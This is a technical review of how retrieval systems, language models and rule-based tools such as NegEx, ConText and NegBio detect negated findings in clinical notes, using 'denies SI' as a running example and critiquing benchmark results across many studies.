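In 2016, Kuhn and Eickhoff studied negation in search queries. They used 60 invented case reports as queries to find relevant medical articles. When a report said that the patient denied smoking, BM25 still matched it to articles on smoking. Of the first ten results, 34 percent were relevant for the 28 reports without negation and 31 percent for the 32 reports with negation.

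The researchers tried two fixes. One tagged negated words in both the queries and the articles, so that a negated "diabetes" counted as a different word. The other lowered each article's score in proportion to how well it matched the negated part of the query. Either fix closed 65 percent of the gap, but that was only about seven more relevant articles across all 32 queries. The researchers chose their settings using the same reports they tested on, so the true gain may be smaller.

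### Finding evidence that contradicts a claim

*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, March 2026) seemed to show that word search handles negation far better than embeddings do. The researchers built a system for a competition in which software had to find research abstracts that support or contradict a medical statement. The competition provided no answers to practice on, so they developed the system on SciFact, a set of scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. They used 188 of the claims. The abstracts supported 124 of these and contradicted 64.

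Their measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

> MRR = (1/N) × Σ (1 / rank of the first correct abstract)

N is the number of claims. A claim scores 1 if the first abstract on the list is correct, 0.5 if the first correct abstract is second, and 0 if none of them is correct.

| Search method | MRR, supporting | MRR, contradicting |
|---|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
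| Embeddings with 25 reworded queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues contrast the 0.023 for embeddings alone with the 0.750 for BM25 with the filter, and say that embeddings failed because they could not represent negation. Their own results suggest that the filter accounts for most of the gap. BM25 alone scored only 0.109. With the filter, embeddings scored 0.766, which differs from BM25's 0.750 by about one claim out of 64.

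Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the filter. It splits the abstracts into sentences and keeps only those that contain one of 23 negation phrases based on NegEx. A language model then judges whether each remaining sentence contradicts the claim. Without the filter, the model probably raised more false alarms because it had many more sentences to judge. The filtered systems also searched more abstracts (1,000 instead of 500 for BM25), which may have helped. However, the filter can miss contradictions that don't use a negation phrase.

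The system that scored 0.023 was also flawed because it averaged two probabilities of contradiction, one from abstract to claim and one from claim to abstract. In one case, the claim was that a protein was associated with better outcomes in breast cancer, while the abstract linked it to a poor prognosis. The model gave a 99 percent probability of contradiction in one direction and 0 percent in the other, so the average was only 50 percent even though the contradiction was clear. The formula then subtracted a penalty for apparent agreement.

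Sahoo and colleagues entered the filtered BM25 system in the competition, partly because it needed less computation to search PubMed's 30 million abstracts. Its F1 for contradicting evidence was 8.57 out of 100, which still placed the team second. The score was much higher on SciFact, a smaller collection, and neither test used patient records.

### Nearly identical texts

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, compared the two kinds of search more directly. They had a language model rewrite documents to reverse one claim and leave the rest alone, which produced about 63,000 pairs of original and rewritten documents. In one pair, the statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". When the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84 percent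 of pairs. Two recent embedding models, from Qwen and Jina, did so in 58 and 56 percent of pairs, when chance would give 50 percent.

The edit barely changed the embeddings, but BM25's result does not show that it can handle negation. The queries were general topics, so neither version was the right answer. BM25 may have ranked the original higher because the edit removed a query word. It also scores longer texts slightly lower, so adding "not" can be enough to rank the edited version below the original.

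NevIR, another test, does have right answers. Each item has two passages that differ in a negation and two queries, one for each passage. A system passes an item only if it ranks the correct passage higher for both queries, so random ranking passes 25 percent of the time. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a search system that combined embeddings with BM25. It was right on 52 percent of single queries but passed only 10.8 percent of items. A system scores below chance like this when it tends to prefer the same passage whichever query it gets.

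### Repairs and their costs

The cheapest repair is an adapter, which adjusts existing embeddings without retraining the model. Cao's version uses sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. For each position k in the embedding, it measures how much that position helps to bring the paraphrase closer than the negation. It averages this over all the sets to get v_k and gives the position a weight:

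> w_k = exp(a × v_k) / Σ exp(a × v_j)

The sum runs over all positions, and increasing a puts more emphasis on negation. In the two-number example, tripling the second number would lower the similarity of "Reports SI" and "Denies SI" from 0.98 to 0.83.

On simple negations, the adapter raised average accuracy at choosing the paraphrase over the negation from 77 to 82 percent, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test that mixed negations with antonyms, training on 200 examples raised accuracy from 59 to 74 percent, but weights learned from the simple negations added only about 2 points. An adapter for clinical notes would therefore probably need clinical examples.

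Truong and colleagues retrained an encoder using 248,000 sets of three sentences. The training pushed each sentence away from its negation and pulled it toward a hedged version, such as "I will probably go to school". Before training, the model rated "Global warming is real" as closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). Afterward, the similarity scores were 0.39 and 0.85.

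The share of NevIR items the model passed rose from 8 to 41 percent. On altered statements from biomedical papers, the correlation between its similarity scores and the intended scores rose from 0.16 to 0.47. But its average score on general search tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8. The treatment of hedging could also cause problems in medical records, where "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" need different labels.

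Ralev and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained four models to separate sentences from near-copies with a negation or a changed word order. General search scores fell by 8 to 9 percent in three small models and by 40 percent in a larger one. The loss seems to be smaller in medical image search. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested a chest X-ray model that often returned images of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) for queries that excluded it. Further training improved results on negated and mixed queries by about 10 to 15 percent but slightly worsened them on positive ones.

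*E-SENS* (2026) revives subtraction for queries that exclude a topic. It scores each document by its similarity to the whole query minus its similarity to the excluded topic. Subtracting more keeps out more unwanted documents but also loses more wanted ones. This would probably work badly for denied symptoms, because notes that affirm suicidal ideation (SI) are so similar to "denies SI" that excluding that phrase would lower their scores too.

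A more promising approach is to search by topic first and then have another model read the query together with each of the top results. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) found that only models that read the query and text together did reasonably well on both of their negation tests. When Bian and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-14B grade the top 20 passages, the share of NevIR items passed rose from 10.8 to 59.0 percent. In 27 percent of cases the two passages got the same grade, so the original search order decided between them. These ties accounted for most of the remaining errors.

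Rereading the first 20 results can't help someone who needs to find every suicidal patient in a hospital, because the relevant notes may be much further down the list. For that task, software has to label each mention as affirmed or denied before the search begins. Kuhn and Eickhoff describe an earlier system for patient records, NegFlag, that added "n0" to the front of every negated term. It increased the share of relevant records in the first ten results by only 2.9 percent. Any such system also depends on how accurately the software labels negation.

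## Sentence-pair tests: when a denial counts as a contradiction

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes a contradiction by showing it two sentences and asking how the second relates to the first, a task called natural language inference (NLI). Current models do well on it, and they probably label most denials as contradictions when the other sentence affirms the same finding. It is harder to tell why, because most sentences in the main medical test that deny a finding from the first sentence are contradictions, so a model could score well just by linking words like "denies" with that label.

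### The three labels

The first sentence in an NLI test is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, define the three possible labels by considering every situation in which the premise is true:

- Entailment: the hypothesis is true in all of these situations.
- Contradiction: the hypothesis is false in all of them.
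- Neutral: the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

"Denies SI, plan or intent" entails "denies SI" (suicidal ideation), but "denies SI" does not entail the longer statement, because the patient may not have answered about a plan. Order doesn't matter for a contradiction, because the two statements can't both be true. Models' judgments sometimes change with the order anyway, as the breast cancer example from Sahoo and colleagues showed.

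The neutral label covers everything from unrelated sentences to strong evidence that falls short of proof, such as the overdose in the invented note.

### Four pairs worked by hand

The right label depends on whether the sentences describe the patient's thoughts or only what somebody said or wrote.

| Pair | As statements about her thoughts | As statements about what she said or what a note contains |
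|---|---|---|
| "Reports SI" / "Denies SI", same day | Contradiction | Neutral, unless both record the same answer |
| "Reports SI" / "Denies SI", a week later | Neutral | Neutral |
| "Denies SI" / "Attempted suicide last year" | Neutral | Neutral |
| "Denies SI" / "No mention of SI" | Neutral | Contradiction if both describe the same note |

Only the same-day pair is a contradiction about the patient, and only if both statements refer to the same part of the day, since suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours. She could also have told a nurse "yes" in the morning and a psychiatrist "no" at noon. Both notes would then accurately record what she said, but the clinician would still need to find out which answer to believe.

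A week is long enough for her thoughts to change, so the later denial doesn't contradict the earlier report. She may have improved, or she may have stopped telling staff about them. A model given the two sentences without their dates will reasonably treat them as describing the same moment.

Last year's suicide attempt, like the 2019 attempt in the invented note, is consistent with a denial of current suicidal thoughts but would contradict "denies any previous suicide attempt".

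"No mention of SI" is a statement about a record. If a reviewer writes it about a note that contains "denies SI", the reviewer is wrong, because a denial is a mention. If it describes a different note, both statements can be true. In either case, "no mention of SI" adds no information about whether the patient had suicidal thoughts. A model that turned it into "no SI" would wrongly conclude that the two statements agree about the patient.

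### How clinicians wrote MedNLI

*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018) introduced MedNLI, the best-known medical NLI test. Romanov and Shivade took 4,683 sentences from the past medical history sections of intensive-care notes. Over six weeks, four clinicians wrote three new sentences for each, one that was definitely true of the patient (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). This produced 14,049 sentence pairs.

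The instructions gave "Patient has type II diabetes" as an example. A clinician could write "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" as the true sentence, "Patient has hypertension" as the possible one and "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" as the false one. A clinician can easily contradict a note about someone in intensive care by writing that the patient is well, as in this false sentence, or by adding "no" or "denies" to a finding.

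In a pilot, two radiologists labeled each other's pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. With three equally common labels, that means they chose the same label for about 85 percent of pairs. They disagreed mostly over whether a sentence was definitely or only possibly true. One would choose a label based on what is generally true, while the other would consider exceptions, such as that the "patient might be lying". A reader faces the same uncertainty with "denies SI". The final collection has only one clinician's label for each pair, so it doesn't show where other clinicians would have disagreed.

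At least one published example has a label that assumes the patient's denial is true. The premise is "Denied headache, sinus tenderness, or congestion", the hypothesis is "Patient has headaches", and the expected label is contradiction. Most of the 2018 models predicted neutral. That answer is right if "denied" means only that the patient reported no headache, but the models were probably right by luck, because they also predicted neutral for "Head CT was negative for bleed" and "The patient has intracranial hemorrhage", where the contradiction doesn't depend on what the patient said.

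These models handled up to 75 percent of negations correctly. The best basic model scored 73.5 percent on the whole test, so negation does not seem to have been unusually hard.

### Words that give away the label

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that this way of writing test sentences leaves clues to the answer. They studied SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections in general English for which paid online workers had written the hypotheses. Given an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote as the contradiction that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

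The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without seeing the premises, it chose the right label for 67 percent of SNLI pairs and about 53 percent of MultiNLI pairs, compared with around 35 percent for always choosing the most common label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction.

They then tested three full NLI models, which read both sentences. On SNLI, these models scored 92 to 93 percent on pairs the simple classifier had got right, but only 69 to 73 percent on pairs it had got wrong. Their overall scores of 85 to 87 percent therefore overstated their ability at inference.

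Negation is a strong but rare clue to contradiction in SNLI. According to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), 58.4 percent of negated hypotheses were contradictions, but only 3.3 percent of contradictions contained a negation. Some phrases are even more reliable clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

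In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) looked for the same problem in MedNLI. Their classifier used only the hypothesis and still scored 62.6 percent, while guessing would score 33.3 percent. It identified 345 of the 474 contradictions in the test set (73 percent), compared with 61 percent of neutral hypotheses and 54 percent of entailed ones.

Some of the words and phrases most typical of contradictions were negations, such as "denies pain", "no treatment" and "no history of falls". The others described good health, such as "normal heart rhythm" and "normal blood sugars", which are uncommon in intensive care. Each of the top phrases appeared in only about 0.3 percent of contradictions, so the classifier must have used many small clues.

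Herlihy and Rudinger also tested a broader pattern, in which the hypothesis repeats a medical concept from the premise and adds a negation (such as "no" or "denies") or a word such as "normal" or "healthy". Contradictions made up 83.8 percent of the pairs that fit this pattern. When the researchers removed pairs that were easy for simple classifiers, their own classifier's score fell to 40 percent, barely above the 37 percent from always choosing the most common label among the remaining pairs.

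These clues don't make the labels wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. "Denies pain" does contradict "has severe pain". But a third of MedNLI pairs are contradictions, whereas a routine clinic note can contain a long list of denials that conflict with nothing. A model that had learned to treat "denies" as a sign of contradiction would do well on MedNLI but wrongly flag contradictions in many ordinary notes.

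### Scores of current models

*HealMed*, a medical test in nine languages published in August 2026, includes 150 MedNLI pairs. The researchers gave the models no worked examples and told them to answer with a single letter. The table shows some of the English results and, for comparison, two older scores on the full MedNLI test set.

| Model | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.3 |
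| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3 |
| o4-mini | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B (medical) | 88.0 |
| MediPhi (medical, 3.8 billion parameters) | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.3 |
| Best basic model in 2018 | 73.5 |
| Classifier that saw only the hypothesis, 2021 | 62.6 |

With only 150 pairs, a score near 90 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way. GPT-5.4 got nine fewer pairs right than the two leading models, so the order of the top models means little. Scores were lower in some other languages. In Zulu, Claude Sonnet 5 fell to 81.3 percent and Llama 3.3 to 30.7 percent.

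*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports similar English scores for earlier OpenAI models: 88.6 percent for GPT-5-mini, 87.6 percent for GPT-4.1, 86.3 percent for GPT-5 and 80.8 percent for GPT-4o. Oddly, GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-5-mini. One possible reason is that models are now close to the limit of what MedNLI can measure. If two clinicians agree on about 85 percent of pairs, another clinician would have accepted some of the answers marked wrong.

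### Inference or a reaction to the word

Current models do more than react to words like "denies". The best ones score almost 30 points above a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, so they must also be using the premise for many pairs. Their prompts contained no MedNLI examples from which to pick up such clues, but they may have learned them earlier from SNLI and MultiNLI, which are public and could easily be in their training data.

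It is unknown how much the clues still contribute. Neither of the 2026 studies seems to report separate scores for pairs that contain a denial, or to test the models with the premise removed.

A better test would keep the denial the same and change the other sentence. Suppose the hypothesis is always "Patient denies chest pain":

- "Reports crushing chest pain this morning" makes it a contradiction.
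- "Told the nurse she has no chest pain" makes it an entailment.
- "Admitted with chest pain in 2019" makes it neutral.

A model that relied on the word "denies" would answer "contradiction" all three times. Relying on negation words would also fail on some MedNLI pairs, such as "No CP or fevers" (CP is chest pain) and "Patient has no angina", which clinicians labeled as entailment. But these pairs are a minority, so a model could get most of them wrong and still score well overall.

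### Reworded statements about clinical trials

An earlier competition, *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), tested whether models noticed when a statement's meaning changed. It used NLI4CT, a set of 2,400 expert-labeled statements about breast cancer trials. Jullien and colleagues created 5,000 altered versions of the test statements with the help of a language model and checked them by hand. One original statement said that a treatment protocol "lasts a total of 14 days". A paraphrase kept the meaning, while a contradictory version said that the protocol "spans an entire year".

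The organizers scored the systems on two new measures as well as F1. Here f is a system's answer, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction:

> faithfulness = (1/N) × Σ |f(original) − f(altered)|
>
> consistency = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |f(original) − f(altered)|)

When an alteration reverses the correct label, the system should change its answer. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which it does, counting only originals it had labeled correctly. Consistency is the share of cases in which the system keeps its answer when an alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, whether or not that answer was right. A system needs to do well on both, because one that changed its answer after every alteration would have perfect faithfulness.

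| Team and model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FZI-WIM, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Edinburgh, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| YNU-HPCC, DeBERTa (an encoder) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| CRCL, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| iML, SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The CRCL and iML systems had the same F1 on the original statements, but iML changed its answer in only 28 percent of the cases where it should have. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) reports that the team's faithfulness on contradictory rewordings rose from 0.80 when the model gave only a label to 0.90 when it reasoned through the problem several times and took the most common answer.

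Changing "14 days" to "an entire year" creates a contradiction without any negating word. GPT-4's faithfulness of 0.95 therefore suggests that in 2024 models could already recognize many contradictions from their content. NLI4CT is less informative about denials because it has no neutral label. A system comparing "denies SI" with "attempted suicide last year" would have no correct label to choose.

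### Knowing the facts and drawing the inference

In a 2025 study, Jullien and colleagues tried to separate a model's knowledge from its ability to make inferences. They wrote ten examples for each of four tasks and collected ten answers to each example from six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They also asked the models to judge true and false statements about the facts needed to solve each example.

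| Task | What the model has to judge | Facts right (%) | Inference right (%) | Best model on inference (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Causal attribution | Whether results show that a treatment worked | 93 | 46 | 77 |
| Compositional grounding | Whether a drug, dose and patient go together | 96 | 5 | 19 |
| Epistemic verification | Whether the evidence supports a diagnosis | 93 | 24 | 33 |
| Risk state abstraction | Which dangers matter most or remain possible | 86 | 9 | 27 |

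These averages come from the published scores for each model, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The overall average for inference is 21 percent, slightly below the 25 percent the researchers report. By either figure, the models did worse than guessing among three labels.

In one example, a woman with a mild fever and pain over the kidney "denies coughing" and suspects a kidney infection. The hypothesis is "Pneumonia is ruled out for this patient." A model answered that the hypothesis followed, because pneumonia seemed unlikely. The researchers labeled the pair a contradiction because nobody has done the tests that would exclude pneumonia. When asked directly whether pneumonia was still possible, the model correctly said it was. A model would make the same mistake if it read "denies SI" (suicidal ideation) and concluded that the patient was not at risk.

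The size of the gap is doubtful, however, because some of the expected labels don't fit the researchers' own definitions. In one causal example, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with a cream, and the hypothesis is that the cream speeds up healing. The label should be neutral, because nobody can tell whether the cream sped up healing without a comparison group. The expected label in the task's template is "contradiction", but elsewhere the paper describes a model's answer of "neutral" as correct.

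A cautious model could lose many points this way. The models gave the same answer to an example about 87 percent of the time, so they seem to have applied some rule consistently, and in some cases that rule may have been a stricter definition of contradiction. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, had the best score on two of the four tasks, which is also suspicious. The examples show that models can fail to use a fact available to them, but the averages don't reliably show how often this happens.

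The study's way of representing clinical statements is more useful for denials. It treats each sentence as one person's claim, which a reader accepts unless stronger evidence conflicts with it. For example, a weight of 150 kg and a body mass index of 17 can't both be right, because the patient would have to be almost three meters tall. The reader should then reject the less credible claim, or answer "neutral" if both are equally credible. Here, "denies SI" is the patient's claim, and a model must weigh it against the other evidence. The examples tested only clinicians' doubtful diagnoses, though, and real conflicts often involve statements across a whole chart.

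### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

"Denies SI" is evidence, though sometimes weak, that the patient has no suicidal thoughts. A note that doesn't mention SI is usually much weaker evidence. Whether a reader may treat silence as a "no" depends on the kind of record. A train timetable is supposed to be complete, so if it lists no train at three o'clock, there isn't one. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. It is unsafe for suicidal thoughts in a medical chart, where silence may mean that nobody asked, so a more cautious reader would answer "unknown".

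Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a stated rule for interpreting "not". They generated 120 logic puzzles, most of which contained circular rules. A simple medical version might have two rules: the pain is muscular if it is not from the kidney, and it is from the kidney if it is not muscular. Suppose there is no other evidence and the question is whether the pain is muscular. The researchers used four readings of "not", and each gives a different result:

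- Failure to prove: a claim is false if every attempt to prove it fails. Here the search goes around in circles and never ends.
- Three-valued: a claim can be true, false or undefined. Here it is undefined.
- True in some solution: the answer is yes, because "muscular" is one consistent solution.
- True in every solution: the answer is no, because "kidney" is another.

The table shows how often each model gave the right answer under the reading named in the prompt.

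| Model | Failure to prove (%) | Three-valued (%) | Some solution (%) | Every solution (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 81 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59 | 74 | 72 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43 | 31 | 72 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 36 | 62 | 67 |

Most of o4-mini's errors were answers of "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". On questions where "undefined" was correct, Llama 3 gave a definite yes or no 74 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 71 percent. DeepSeek-R1's figure probably exaggerates the problem, because its written reasoning often reached "undefined" before it chose another option. All three open models also changed their answers in more than half of cases when the researchers reordered the rules.

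When the prompt did not specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 puzzles. They gave a definite answer only if the rules had at least one consistent solution and every solution led to the same answer. Otherwise, they said the answer could not be determined.

This caution may not carry over to a chart that doesn't mention a finding. In these puzzles, "undefined" comes only from circular rules, and all four readings still count a claim as false if nothing supports it. The puzzles are artificial and contain no patient notes. In them, the strongest models can follow an unusual rule about "not" when the prompt states it clearly, so it would be reasonable to tell a model explicitly how to treat findings that a note doesn't mention.

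Bao and colleagues also found that the open models did better when told to write down whether each claim was true, false or undefined before answering. On a separate set of 44 puzzles, accuracy under the three-valued reading rose from 59 to 82 percent for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62 to 69 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49 to 62 percent for Llama 3. For a medical note, the equivalent would be to have the model mark each finding as affirmed, denied or not mentioned before looking for contradictions.

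## Rules and trained classifiers tested on annotated notes

In tests on annotated notes, hand-written rules and encoder models both do well when the notes resemble the ones their developers worked from, but often do much worse on notes from elsewhere. Most of these tests date from 2001 to 2022, so they are outdated as a guide to the best software available, though some of the programs are still in use.

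Most of the studies treat the negated finding as the case to be found, so their precision and recall refer to absent findings.

### NegEx step by step

Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, introduced NegEx, which handles one sentence at a time. In its later form it works like this:

1. Another program finds the medical terms in the sentence. If it misses a term, NegEx can't mark it absent.
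2. NegEx looks for a cue from a fixed list. Most cues, such as "no" and "denies", negate what follows. A few, such as "unlikely", negate what comes before.
3. It skips false cues, which contain a negating word but don't make a finding absent, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacteria) and "not rule out".
4. It sets the scope, which allows up to five words between the cue and the finding but ends early at a terminating word such as "but".
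5. It marks every finding within the scope as absent and leaves the rest as affirmed.

In "Denies suicidal ideation but took an overdose", the cue is "denies" and the findings are "suicidal ideation" and "overdose". NegEx marks suicidal ideation absent because it comes straight after the cue. NegEx counts a medical term as one word, so four words separate "denies" from "overdose". That is close enough that the 2001 version, which had no terminating words, would have marked the overdose absent too. The later version stops at "but" and gets both findings right.

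The later version still fails on "Denies suicidal ideation, took an overdose". Neither the comma nor "took" ends the scope of "Denies", so the program marks the overdose, the most urgent fact in the sentence, as absent. Chapman and colleagues found the same kind of error in "no cyanosis and positive edema", where the patient does have edema (swelling). NegEx can also miss a denial entirely, for example in a form field where the answer follows a colon.

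The test of NegEx used 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients in Pittsburgh, in which three physicians had judged 1,235 findings. NegEx marked 316 findings absent, 267 of them correctly, for a precision of 84.5 percent. Its recall was 77.8 percent. An older program negated everything from the negation cue to the end of the sentence, which gave it higher recall (88.3 percent) but lower precision (68.4 percent).

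About a third of NegEx's false alarms came from one mistaken entry in its list of negation phrases, "versus", which in "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt, not negation. "Denies" correctly marked a negated finding all 7 times it appeared, and "denied" did so 9 times out of 10. "Not" did so only 58 percent of the time, because its effect on a finding depends on the verb. "We did not detect an infection" means there is no infection, while "We did not treat the infection" means there is one.

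### ConText and NegBio

Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, extended the method to also identify when a finding occurred and who had it. By default, ConText labels each finding as affirmed, recent and the patient's own, and it changes these labels only when it finds a relevant cue. It also extends a cue's scope to the end of the sentence unless a terminating word comes first, which helps with long lists of denied symptoms.

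In the invented note, ConText would use "mother" to attribute the suicide to someone other than the patient, and "return" to mark the suicidal thoughts in the last line as hypothetical. But it would probably label "Overdose in 2019" as recent, because a year alone matches none of its cues for the past, which were words such as "history" and "previous" and phrases such as "for the last 3 weeks".

Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on 90 emergency reports containing 1,620 mentions of respiratory and related conditions. Recall and precision were both 97 percent for negation, but 67 and 74 percent for past conditions. The program identified only four of the eight conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient. It missed some negations because its list of negation terms lacked "denying", which the 2001 list had included.

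The 97 percent isn't directly comparable with NegEx's earlier scores. ConText handled only 55 conditions, and the program that found them had already dealt with some negations, such as the one in "afebrile". One physician also set the correct answers after reviewing his disagreements with the software.

*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses grammar instead of word distance to detect negation. It first identifies how the words in a sentence depend on each other. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", both findings depend on "clear", so NegBio marks both absent, however many words come between. It also labels uncertain findings separately.

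On a set of radiology reports, NegBio had a precision of 96.1 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for NegEx, but its recall was lower, at 95.7 percent compared with 98.7 percent. On general clinical notes, the two programs' F1 scores were almost equal, at 93.3 and 93.1 percent. Those notes seem to be the public NegEx test set from Pittsburgh, since the counts match, which would favor NegEx.

Grammar rules need sentences that software can parse, but clinicians often write fragments without verbs. Peng and colleagues list such fragments among the main causes of NegBio's errors, along with double negatives such as "cannot exclude". A parser would probably handle "Denies suicidal ideation but took an overdose" correctly but might misparse "Denies SI, OD tonight".

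Profitlich and Sonntag (2021), in *A Case Study on Pros and Cons of Regular Expression Detection*, tried both approaches on German kidney patients' records. They concluded that grammar was neither a good alternative to NegEx nor a satisfactory addition. They also cut the list of cues from 506 to 56 without losing accuracy. Tables were a problem because they had no punctuation, so the software joined many rows into one long "sentence". Under ConText's rule, one "no" near the top of such a table could negate everything below it.

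### From one hospital to another

By 2014, high published scores had led many researchers to consider negation a solved problem. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, tested that belief on four collections of annotated text:

- SHARP: radiology reports from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Seattle.
- i2b2: mostly discharge summaries, from hospitals in Boston and Pittsburgh.
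- MiPACQ: Mayo Clinic notes, medical encyclopedia articles and questions from physicians.
- NegEx test set: sentences from six types of Pittsburgh report.

They compared an unmodified version of NegEx with a classifier that learned from labeled examples. The table gives F1 for negated findings, in percent.

| Test collection | Share of findings negated (%) | NegEx | Classifier trained on the other three | Classifier trained on the same collection |
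|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHARP | 4.2 | 62.3 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| i2b2 | 19.5 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 93.6 |
| MiPACQ | 9.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| NegEx test set | 20.7 | 95.3 | 69.9 | not tested |

NegEx scored 95.3 percent at the hospital where it was developed and 13 to 33 points lower elsewhere. The trained classifier scored above 93 percent on SHARP and i2b2 when its training data included examples from the same collection, but it also dropped by 10 to 15 points without them.

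NegEx's F1 dropped on SHARP partly because only 48 of the 1,154 findings in the test notes were negated, and precision falls when the cases being detected are rare. If NegEx had made errors at the same rate as in Pittsburgh, assuming equal precision and recall there, its F1 on SHARP would have been about 85 percent. It scored 62.3, so more than half of the drop has other causes.

One reason for the loss is that annotators followed different rules. The i2b2 annotators marked "afebrile" as an absent finding, while the other three groups did not because it has no separate negating word. Words and abbreviations with a built-in negation made up 8.3 percent of i2b2's negated findings. But a program that missed all of them and made no other mistakes would still have an F1 of about 96 percent, so this difference explains little of the loss.

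Rules about what counts as a finding may have mattered more. About half of the terms marked in SHARP's test notes were body parts, and the annotators labeled none of them as negated. In a phrase like "no chest pain", NegEx would mark "chest" as negated along with "pain", which would count as an error.

Differences in what clinicians write about also affect a trained classifier. The SHARP notes had only one example of a patient "denying" something, in this case smoking. When Wu and colleagues ranked the clues that best predicted negation in each collection, the word "denies" shortly before a finding came 22nd in i2b2 and 1,195th in SHARP. A classifier trained on SHARP would have almost no chance to learn what "denies" means, and could easily misread a psychiatric note that uses the word.

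Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the losses by the length or type of the findings. Adding training data from other places didn't reliably help. Training on a fifth of the i2b2 training notes worked about as well on SHARP and MiPACQ as training on all of them. Training on i2b2 alone gave 95.4 percent on the NegEx test set, perhaps because i2b2 includes Pittsburgh notes, but adding SHARP and MiPACQ lowered this to 69.9 percent. Wu and colleagues advised labeling some local notes and adapting the program to them.

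*Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* cites an evaluation of NegEx on pathology reports in which precision ranged from 19 to 84 percent, depending on the section.

### Encoder models for assertion status

van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes*, tested whether encoder models would do better, both on familiar notes and on new ones. They gave each model a whole sentence with a marker on either side of one finding, and trained it to label that finding as present, possible or absent. They left out i2b2's other three labels (hypothetical, conditional and someone else's), which together covered only 6 percent of findings. Their results therefore don't show whether an encoder would assign the mother's suicide to the right person.

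The best model had been pretrained on biomedical papers and discharge summaries. On i2b2 it reached an F1 of 97.2 percent for absent findings and 78.6 percent for possible ones, compared with 93.9 and 64.3 percent for the best earlier program. Two annotators then labeled 5,000 findings in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and the researchers tested the model on them without further training. The table shows F1 in percent.

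| Text | Present | Possible | Absent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| i2b2 discharge summaries | 97.9 | 78.6 | 97.2 |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 95.1 | 66.3 | 93.9 |
| MIMIC-III physician letters | 92.9 | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| MIMIC-III nurse letters | 96.7 | 71.0 | 90.0 |
| MIMIC-III radiology reports | 95.0 | 69.1 | 97.7 |
| Scientific publications | – | 59.3 | 84.5 |

For absent findings in clinical notes, the model lost at most 8 points, far less than NegEx lost in the 2014 comparison. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but this test was also easier. The annotators of the new notes followed the i2b2 rules, which removed one cause of disagreement. MIMIC-III comes from a Boston hospital that had also supplied notes to i2b2, and the model's earlier training had included MIMIC-III text, though not the labels. Some groups were also small, with only 66 absent findings in the physician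 letters.

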